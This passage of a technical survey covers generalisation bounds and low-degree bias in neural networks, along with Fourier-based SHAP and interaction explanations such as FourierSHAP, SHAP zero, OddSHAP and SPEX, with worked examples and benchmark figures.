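Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images with two classes. For a convolutional network, the bound was 13.4% on handwritten digits (actual error 2.3%) and 48.5% on the photographs of CIFAR10 (actual error 32.0%). For a fully connected network on CIFAR10 it was 51.8%, which is vacuous. The 13.4% bound implies that a random network produces the correct training labels with a probability of roughly $2^{-2,000}$, vastly larger than the $2^{-10,000}$ chance of guessing them all correctly. As they randomised more of the labels, the bound and the actual error rose together.

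The most doubtful assumption is that training picks functions in proportion to $P(f)$. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on their network with seven Boolean inputs and found close agreement, but they tried only one target function and two training methods. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not reach zero training error on this task. The researchers also calculated $P(U)$ from the infinite-width Gaussian process using a further approximation. They report that this approximation seems to overestimate probabilities, and an overestimate of $P(U)$ would make the bound too low.

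De Palma and colleagues describe the same argument with the added premise that real-world functions are usually simple. The bound does not need this premise, because $P(U)$ depends on the actual labels, but the premise would explain why $P(U)$ is often large. Fourier degree is not part of the argument and matters only through the choice of network, since shallow random ReLU networks are biased towards low-degree functions. For a parity of many inputs, the same bias makes $P(U)$ small and the bound useless.

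### Inputs that never occur in training

The PAC-Bayes bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies what networks compute on inputs that this distribution excludes.

Suppose that the target is $x_1x_2$, but $x_2$ is always +1 in training. The function $x_1$ then fits the data equally well, as does any mixture

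$$(1-\alpha)\,x_1 + \alpha\,x_1x_2 .$$

When $x_2 = -1$, the mixture outputs $(1-2\alpha)x_1$, while the target is $-x_1$. With $\alpha = 0$, the network's output has the wrong sign on every unseen input, and the mean squared error there is 4. More training examples can't help, because they all have $x_2 = +1$.

As in the earlier example of two parities that agree on the training set, gradient descent from zero splits the target between the two terms in proportion to their eigenvalues. For a very wide network in which only the last layer learns, these are the eigenvalues $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of the conjugate kernel, so

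$$\alpha = \frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1+\mu_2} .$$

With 100 inputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, this is about 0.006. The network learns $x_1$ almost exactly.

The least-degree solution is the function that fits the training data with the least Fourier weight at the highest degree, then the least at the next degree, and so on. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest network weights, which favours the least-degree solution because high-degree terms need larger network weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that wide networks in which only the last layer learns approach the least-degree solution as $n$ grows, if the target depends on a fixed number of inputs and the activation expresses all the relevant degrees well enough. They also prove similar results for some linear networks with small initial weights.

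ReLUs only partly satisfy the condition on the activation, because they express odd degrees above 1 weakly. In one experiment, the target was $x_0x_1x_2 + x_0x_3x_4x_5$, and $x_0$ was always +1 in training. The ReLU network replaced the first term with $x_1x_2$, but split the second equally between $x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_0x_3x_4x_5$.

Results vary across other architectures. Transformers in which every position can attend to every other came close to the least-degree solution in three tests with 15 inputs. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers kept part of the high-degree terms. For transformers whose positions attend only to earlier ones, the result depended on where the two relevant inputs were. Without position vectors, $\alpha$ was 0.55 and 0.47 for two of eight arrangements and at most 0.15 for the others. Even at $\alpha = 0.55$, the output on unseen inputs is only about $-0.1x_1$,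 which has the right sign but a mean squared error of 0.81.

The bias also weakened when there were few irrelevant inputs. A transformer was trained on a parity of four inputs, one of which was constant in training. With no other inputs, it nearly recovered the true function, but its coefficient on the true term fell quickly as irrelevant inputs were added.

### Longer inputs than in training

Let +1 stand for an empty position, so that the number of −1s acts as the length of the input. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that if the last positions are always +1 in training, the least-degree solution ignores them. This is because replacing those positions by +1 in any solution preserves its fit to the training data and lowers the degree of every term that contained them. The least-degree solution is therefore wrong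 for every target that depends on those positions.

It also fails if the −1s can be anywhere but each training example has at most $r$ of them. For the parity of three inputs and $r = 1$, the least-degree solution is $x_1+x_2+x_3-2$. This is correct on inputs with at most one −1, but when all three are −1 it outputs −5 instead of −1. Errors grow quickly with the number of inputs. For 15 inputs and $r = 6$, the least-degree solution outputs 242,815 instead of −1 when all the inputs are −1, while always outputting 0 would be off by only 1.

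Trained networks only partly match this solution. When Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of 15 inputs, shorter training inputs led to a smaller coefficient on the full parity and larger coefficients on low-degree terms.

### Low-degree bias and world models

A preference for low degree could also lead a network to recover the variables that generated its data. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) assumes that an observed input $x$ is an invertible function of hidden bits $z$. A model maps $x$ to a representation with as many bits as $z$, then applies a separate function for each task. The paper defines a world model as a representation that recovers $z$ up to simple changes, and low-degree bias as a preference for the smallest total degree of these functions.

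With a single task, a representation never lowers the total degree, so minimising total degree does not favour learning one. With many tasks, the representation's degree counts only once towards the total because the tasks share it. For ten hidden bits, the paper's result guarantees a lower total degree if the representation lowers the degree of more than 100 tasks by one each.

An example with two hidden bits shows why the true variables can have an advantage. Instead of the true variables $(z_1, z_2)$, a model could use $(u_1, u_2) = (z_1, z_1z_2)$, which contains the same information. The task $z_2$ becomes $u_1u_2$, with degree 2 instead of 1, while the task $z_1z_2$ becomes $u_2$, with degree 1 instead of 2. If the tasks are random functions with all four coefficients, almost all of them have degree 2 in either representation, so neither gives a lower degree on average. But if some tasks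 are random linear functions of $z$, almost all of these have degree 1 in $z$ and degree 2 in $u$, so the true variables give a lower average degree.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the solution with the smallest total degree recovers $z$, up to the order and signs of its bits, as the number of tasks goes to infinity. The result holds for any number of hidden bits, provided that every maximum degree has a positive probability of being chosen for a task. The theorem assumes that training finds this solution, a much stronger condition than the biases researchers have measured in networks. It also requires some linear tasks, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this condition is often unnecessary.

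They also claim that a world model avoids the errors on longer inputs described above. But this requires the function applied to $z$ to be correct on combinations of hidden bits that do not appear in training, which fitting the training data does not ensure. If that function is itself a least-degree solution, it has the same problem on those unseen combinations.

### A counting bound for sparse surrogates

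If a network is close to a short expansion, we can bound the gap between training and test loss by counting the possible expansions. Consider expansions with 200 terms of degree at most 3 in 100 inputs, with each coefficient stored in 8 bits. About 20 bits ($3\log_2 100$) are enough to identify any of the 166,751 possible terms. Each expansion therefore takes about $200 \times 28 = 5{,}600$ bits, so there are at most $2^{5{,}600}$ of them.

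For one fixed surrogate with a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the test loss exceeds the average loss on $m$ independent examples by more than $g$ with probability at most $e^{-2mg^2}$. Adding up this probability over all the surrogates and setting the total to $\delta$ gives

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{5{,}600\,\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With 50,000 examples, the gap is at most about 0.20. The confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)$ hardly matters, since it is 4.6 for 99% confidence and the first term is 3,900. The bound holds for all the surrogates at once, so we can choose one after seeing the data, but we must fix the number of terms, the maximum degree and the possible coefficient values beforehand.

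The bound depends mainly on sparsity:

| Class of surrogates, 100 inputs | Bits | Largest gap with 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 terms up to degree 3 | 5,600 | 0.20 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the terms | 3,800 | 0.16 |
| 200 terms of any degree | 21,600 | 0.39 |
| All 166,751 terms up to degree 3 | 1.3 million | None below 1 |

A stronger bound applies if a yes-or-no surrogate from the first class makes no training errors. As in the PAC-Bayes argument, a classifier with error $\epsilon$ matches all $m$ training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. Summing this probability over $2^{5,600}$ classifiers limits the error to about 7.5%.

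These bounds apply to the surrogate. For a classifier, the network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. We have to measure that share on new inputs from the data distribution, because the network was fitted to its training set. The new inputs don't need labels, and 10,000 of them are enough to estimate the share to within about 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence. R squared on uniformly random inputs or masks can't replace this measurement.

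For example, if the surrogate has a training error of 5% and disagrees with the network on 10% of new inputs, the network's error is at most about 36%. Testing the network directly on 10,000 labelled examples would measure its error to within 1.5 percentage points. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly warns that bounds of this type can be valid but numerically loose. The counting bound is more useful for explaining why a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can generalise if, on realistic inputs, it behaves like one of a limited number of short expansions.

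### When low-degree bias helps and when it harms

In the example where $x_2$ is always +1, the targets $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ give identical training data, so a network that learns $x_1$ is right if the target is $x_1$ and wrong if it is $x_1x_2$. Low-degree bias helps when the target is the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, and harms when a simpler function fits equally well. Noise in the features can have a similar effect by making a simpler function the better predictor. With too few examples, the bias can also add spurious low-degree terms, but the Walsh-Hadamard regulariser removes most of them.

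Other knowledge about the target can partly correct the bias. Abbe and colleagues arranged the inputs in a circle and trained a transformer on the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring inputs. In training, the first three inputs were never all −1, so the network left out the term $x_0x_1x_2$. They then added a penalty on changes in the output when the inputs are randomly reordered. With this penalty, the network recovered most of the missing term, and its error fell from 8.1 to 0.95. The penalty helped even though this target stays the same under rotations of the circle but not under every reordering.

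The bias towards low degree can help a network learn if the training examples are suitably ordered. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of 30 inputs, first on examples with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. At each stage, the least-degree solution contains terms with one more input than before, until it becomes the full parity. The network learned the parity this way, but failed without the staged order, even with 100,000 examples.

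## Explaining predictions from a sparse expansion

A surrogate's coefficients are enough to calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, without querying the network again. The most common such measure is the SHAP value, which divides one prediction among the inputs. A surrogate also has terms for groups of inputs, and some researchers use these directly as explanations.

### SHAP values

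The underlying formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a reward among cooperating players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the value of the masking function for the input $x^*$ that we want to explain, with the features in $S$ kept and the others filled in from a background dataset. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

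$$\phi_i = \frac1n \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

Suppose we start from a random point in the background dataset and switch the features to their values in $x^*$ one at a time, in random order. The SHAP value $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ switches. For each background point, the changes add up to the same total in any order, so the SHAP values add up to the prediction for $x^*$ minus the average output on the background dataset.

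The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms, which is 4,096 for 13 features and about $5.5\times10^{70}$ for 236. KernelSHAP, a standard method for models that one can only query, samples sets $S$ and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. It repeats this for every prediction.

Switching features one at a time creates mixtures of two real inputs, and some of these mixtures could never occur, especially with one-hot features. Another version of SHAP avoids this by drawing the hidden features from their distribution given the known ones. But it can give a non-zero value to a feature the model doesn't use, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Gorji and colleagues calculate only the version that switches features.

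### The SHAP values of one parity

Let the model be a single parity $\chi_T$, and let the background be a single point $x$. Switching a feature changes the output only if the feature is in $T$ and has different values in $x$ and $x^*$. Let $m$ be the number of such features. Each of them flips the sign of the parity whenever it switches, so they all play the same role and must have equal SHAP values. Each therefore gets

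$$\phi_i = \frac{\chi_T(x^*) - \chi_T(x)}{m} .$$

If $m$ is even, the flips cancel and all the SHAP values are zero. If $m$ is odd, each of the $m$ features that differ from the background point has the SHAP value $-2\chi_T(x)/m$, and the other features in $T$ have the value zero. Gorji and colleagues prove the same result by counting how many terms of the exponential sum cancel.

Suppose both features in a two-feature parity change from +1 to −1. The first to switch changes the output by −2, and the second changes it by +2. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both SHAP values are 0. If all three features in a three-feature parity change from +1 to −1, the successive changes are −2, +2 and −2. Each feature is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each has a SHAP value of −2/3, and the three values sum to the total change of −2.

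SHAP values are linear in the model, so for a whole expansion, one multiplies each parity's SHAP values by its coefficient, adds them up and averages over the background points. Gorji and colleagues' final formula leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt{2^n}$ from their definition of the expansion, but it is correct for coefficients defined as averages. For example, take three-bit majority with $x^* = (+1,+1,+1)$ and the background point $(-1,-1,-1)$. Each feature gets 1 from its linear term and −1/3 from the cubic term, so its SHAP value is 2/3. The three values add up to 2, which is the change in majority from −1 at the background point to +1 at $x^*$.

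With $k$ terms and a background dataset of size $|B|$, computing all $n$ SHAP values takes on the order of $n\,|B|\,k$ operations. For 40 features, 100 background points and 1,000 terms, that is about 4 million operations. The original formula would require about $10^{14}$ evaluations of the network.

### Speed and accuracy

Gorji and colleagues call their method FourierSHAP. It computes one sparse expansion of the whole model and uses it for every prediction. They compared its running time with KernelSHAP's on the network that predicts the running time of a matrix multiplication program:

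| Predictions explained | Background points | KernelSHAP | FourierSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 35 s | 0.014 s |
| 100 | 400 | 133 s | 0.057 s |
| 400 | 100 | 69 s | 0.053 s |
| 400 | 400 | 265 s | 0.213 s |

FourierSHAP was 1,200 to 2,500 times faster, but these times don't include computing the expansion, which is usually the slowest step. The advantage therefore depends on how many predictions are explained using the same expansion.

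They also tested three other methods on their two networks and two tree ensembles, and measured accuracy as the R squared between the computed and the true SHAP values:

- LinRegShap, a version of KernelSHAP that needs fewer queries, was 10 to 10,000 times slower than FourierSHAP.
- DeepLift, which needs access to the activations inside a network, was 10 to 100 times slower on the two networks and also less accurate.
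- FastSHAP trains a second network to output SHAP values directly. At similar speeds, it was less accurate than FourierSHAP on three of the four models. It also needs new training for each background dataset, which took a total of 6 to 10 hours for four background datasets on the matrix multiplication task.

The true SHAP values were estimated by running KernelSHAP with more and more samples until its results stopped changing. On the 13-feature protein data, ten predictions were also checked against the exponential formula. KernelSHAP's default settings are more accurate than many users need, which makes it look slower. On the GB1 protein data, a tenth of the default samples still gave an R squared of 0.991 and took 5 seconds instead of 19. Using this smaller sample would reduce FourierSHAP's speed advantage by a factor of about four, but it would still be hundreds of times faster.

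However, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) later compared eleven methods on eight tasks, with about 100 queries per feature for each, and FourierSHAP had the worst average rank. On film review excerpts of 14 tokens, its mean squared error was 0.019, about 250 times that of LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP. The query budget was probably too small for a sparse transform to find enough terms. FourierSHAP looks most useful when a user wants thousands of explanations of one model with a short expansion, and least useful when each explanation has its own small query budget.

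### Models of DNA and RNA

A DNA sequence has four possible letters at each position, so its expansion needs basis functions for four-valued variables. In *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024) compute a sparse expansion of this kind once. For each sequence, they then convert it into a Möbius expansion around that sequence and divide each term equally among the positions it involves. Hidden positions take all four letters with equal probability.

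They applied SHAP zero to two models used in gene editing. TIGER predicts how well a guide RNA works with the enzyme Cas13d, and inDelphi predicts how a cell repairs its DNA after the enzyme Cas9 cuts it. In the table, SHAP zero's time for each sequence includes an equal share of the time spent on the one-off computation.

| | TIGER | inDelphi |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 26 | 40 |
| Sequences explained | 1,038 | 134 |
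| Correlation with KernelSHAP's values | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Time per sequence, SHAP zero | 6.5 s | 40 min |
| Time per sequence, KernelSHAP | 109 s | 55 min |
| Time per sequence for interactions, SHAP-IQ | 2 hours | 37 hours |

For SHAP values alone, SHAP zero becomes faster than KernelSHAP after 61 sequences for TIGER and, according to the table, after about 97 for inDelphi. It also gives interactions with no extra computation, and its speed advantage is much larger for these. SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions by sampling, was so slow that Tsui and colleagues ran it on only eight sequences for TIGER and four for inDelphi. FastSHAP failed on both models, where its values had correlations of −0.39 and 0.08 with KernelSHAP's.

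Some of the interactions match known biology. In inDelphi, a large positive interaction involves the letters GC at positions 17–18 and again at 21–22. When a cell repairs a cut between two copies of a short motif, it can delete one copy and everything between them, which is four letters here. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so deleting four shifts the reading frame. The interaction for a repeat of TC at positions 18–19 and 21–22 is negative. This repeat leads to a deletion of three letters, which doesn't shift the frame.

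A correlation of 0.83 is high enough to find the most important positions but not to treat the individual values as exact. Tsui and colleagues also show that the expansions predict laboratory measurements better than linear and pairwise models, with correlations of 0.58 for TIGER and 0.74 for inDelphi. This is evidence that the interactions are biologically relevant, but it doesn't measure how closely the expansions match the two networks. The published version, *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2025), adds models of protein fitness.

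### How deleting terms changes SHAP values

The closed form gives the surrogate's SHAP values exactly, so any error comes from the difference between the surrogate and the network. This error is easiest to analyse when hidden features take uniformly random values. A parity then averages to zero until the last of its features has its value from $x^*$. Each feature is equally likely to be the last, so

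$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\hat f(T)\,\chi_T(x^*)}{|T|} .$$

Morales proves a general version of this formula for independent features with any number of values, and uses it to bound the effect of deleting terms. For uniform ±1 inputs, the change in $\phi_i$ is at most

$$\Big(\sum_{\text{deleted } T\ni i} \frac{1}{|T|^2}\Big)^{1/2} \Big(\sum_{\text{deleted } T} \hat f(T)^2\Big)^{1/2} .$$

The first factor depends only on which terms are missing, and it grows exponentially with $n$. If the surrogate keeps all terms up to degree 2, this factor is about 10 for 13 features and about 38,000 for 40. The second factor is the surrogate's root-mean-square error. If a surrogate for 13 features has an R squared of 0.93 and all the missing weight is at degree 3 or higher, this error is 0.26 standard deviations of the output, but the bound allows an error of 2.7 standard deviations in a single SHAP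 value.

The bound is loose because it covers the worst input, where all the deleted terms shift $\phi_i$ in the same direction. The errors are much smaller on average over uniform inputs. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error of $\phi_i$ is the sum of $\hat f(T)^2/|T|^2$ over the deleted terms that contain $i$. In the example, that gives a typical error of at most 0.09 standard deviations. Deleting high-degree terms therefore changes SHAP values less than it changes the predictions, at least on typical inputs.

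### Why SHAP values ignore pairs in a masking function

The parity of two features had SHAP values of zero when both features changed. In a masking function, every variable changes, from masked to kept, so the same cancellation affects every term of even degree. With +1 for kept and −1 for masked, the SHAP values are

$$\phi_i = 2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{\hat f(T)}{|T|} .$$

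Fumagalli and colleagues express this as a property of the masking function itself. Its odd part is half the difference between its value for a mask and its value for the opposite mask, and SHAP values depend only on this part. (Even-degree terms do count in Morales's formula, because that formula expands the model in its inputs and not in the masks.)

In the earlier example of "never fails", the coefficient is 0.725 for "never", −0.075 for "fails" and 1.025 for the pair. The SHAP values are 1.45 for "never" and −0.15 for "fails". The pair's coefficient is the largest of the three, but the SHAP values would be the same if it were zero. Someone who saw only the SHAP values would conclude that "never" is a positive word, and would not learn that the prediction depends on the two words together.

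The odd-part result also explains why it helps to query masks in opposite pairs, as many SHAP estimators already did. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the even part, which would otherwise act as noise. Fumagalli and colleagues built an estimator on this, OddSHAP, which uses ProxySPEX's boosted trees to select large odd-degree terms and then fits them, along with all the linear terms, by a weighted regression. With enough queries, OddSHAP's estimates converge to the true SHAP values even if the selected terms don't describe the function well, whereas the SHAP values of an ordinary surrogate can remain wrong however many queries one makes.

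OddSHAP had the best average rank among the methods benchmarked. With 10,000 queries, using about 1,000 terms instead of linear terms alone reduced its error by a factor of 6 to 62, so higher-degree terms matter even for single-feature scores.

The benchmark also included a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. It did very well on most of the tree models but poorly on the two deep networks, a text classifier and an image classifier. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that such interactions are active in deep networks, and their estimates of the Fourier weight support this. Even terms with little weight can matter here, because the best methods had mean squared errors below 0.0001.

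### Using the interactions themselves

When combinations of inputs matter, one can look at the surrogate's interactions directly. Kang and colleagues compared them with human judgement on HotpotQA, a dataset where annotators have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. They calculated the share of marked sentences in each of the ten most important interactions, then averaged these shares. SPEX scored higher than two methods that consider every set of up to three sentences, regardless of the number of queries. In one text with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

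This score doesn't require finding the right combination, because a single marked sentence counts as a perfect match. And the annotations show what a person needs to answer the question. A model that can answer without those sentences might not use them, and a correct explanation of its output would then differ from the annotations.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked the model whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction involving both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but rewording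 the puzzle and checking whether the error disappears would test it directly.

In another example, a model described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball". SPEX found positive interactions between image patches of the dog and patches of the ball, and negative ones between different parts of the dog. The negative interactions indicate redundancy, because each part of the dog provides much of the same information.

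Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to two problems where the variables are not parts of an input. In the first, the study of training images mentioned earlier, each variable records whether a classifier's training set included a particular CIFAR-10 image. Positive interactions identify training images that help more together than separately, and negative ones identify images that provide similar information.

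In the second, each variable records whether one attention head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active. A transformer layer has several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. The output measures the model's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Butler and colleagues could remove more heads using a surrogate with interactions than using a linear one. This makes sense if some heads are redundant, because a linear surrogate can't represent that removing either of two similar heads does little harm but removing both may do a lot.

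### Is a short expansion understandable?

A list of 100 terms can be hard to understand, even though it is short compared with a network's weights. A parity of three words is +1 when one or all three of them are kept and −1 when none or two are, and few people would describe a sentence this way. The coefficient of a single parity also doesn't show how adding a phrase changes the output, because the change depends on all the other terms that contain the phrase's words.

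Rules that are easy to state can become long in the Fourier basis. For example, the AND of five words has 32 parity terms. Kang and colleagues point out that one can convert a Fourier surrogate into ANDs, which are easier to read. But the conversion amplifies errors in the coefficients of large sets. If the surrogate is missing the five-word parity, the conversion won't recover the five-word rule and will produce spurious rules about smaller groups of words instead.

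The surrogates for language models also each describe only one text. A term for the third and seventh words of one review provides no information about other reviews, and each new text needs its own queries. Expansions of a whole model, as in FourierSHAP and SHAP zero, don't have this limitation, but they exist only for fairly small models with a fixed set of features.

Even a perfect expansion describes only what a network computes, not how. For example, the shallow and deep ReLU networks for parity described earlier have the same single-term expansion, although their internal computations have little in common.

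Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and warn against over-interpreting them. Butler and colleagues reply to the last objection by distinguishing which combinations of inputs matter, which a surrogate shows, from how the model processes those inputs. They regard finding the combinations as a necessary first step before studying the processing. In the text with 128 sentences, for example, a researcher could begin by tracing how the model combines information from the three sentences that SPEX found. Their study of attention heads goes further because its variables are parts of the network, but it still measures only the effect of removing them.

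This is a reasonable use for a surrogate, because a researcher can check the suggested combination with a few more queries. It is riskier to dismiss a combination because it isn't on the list. SPEX's surrogates for the DROP texts left much of the variance unexplained, so important combinations could easily be missing.
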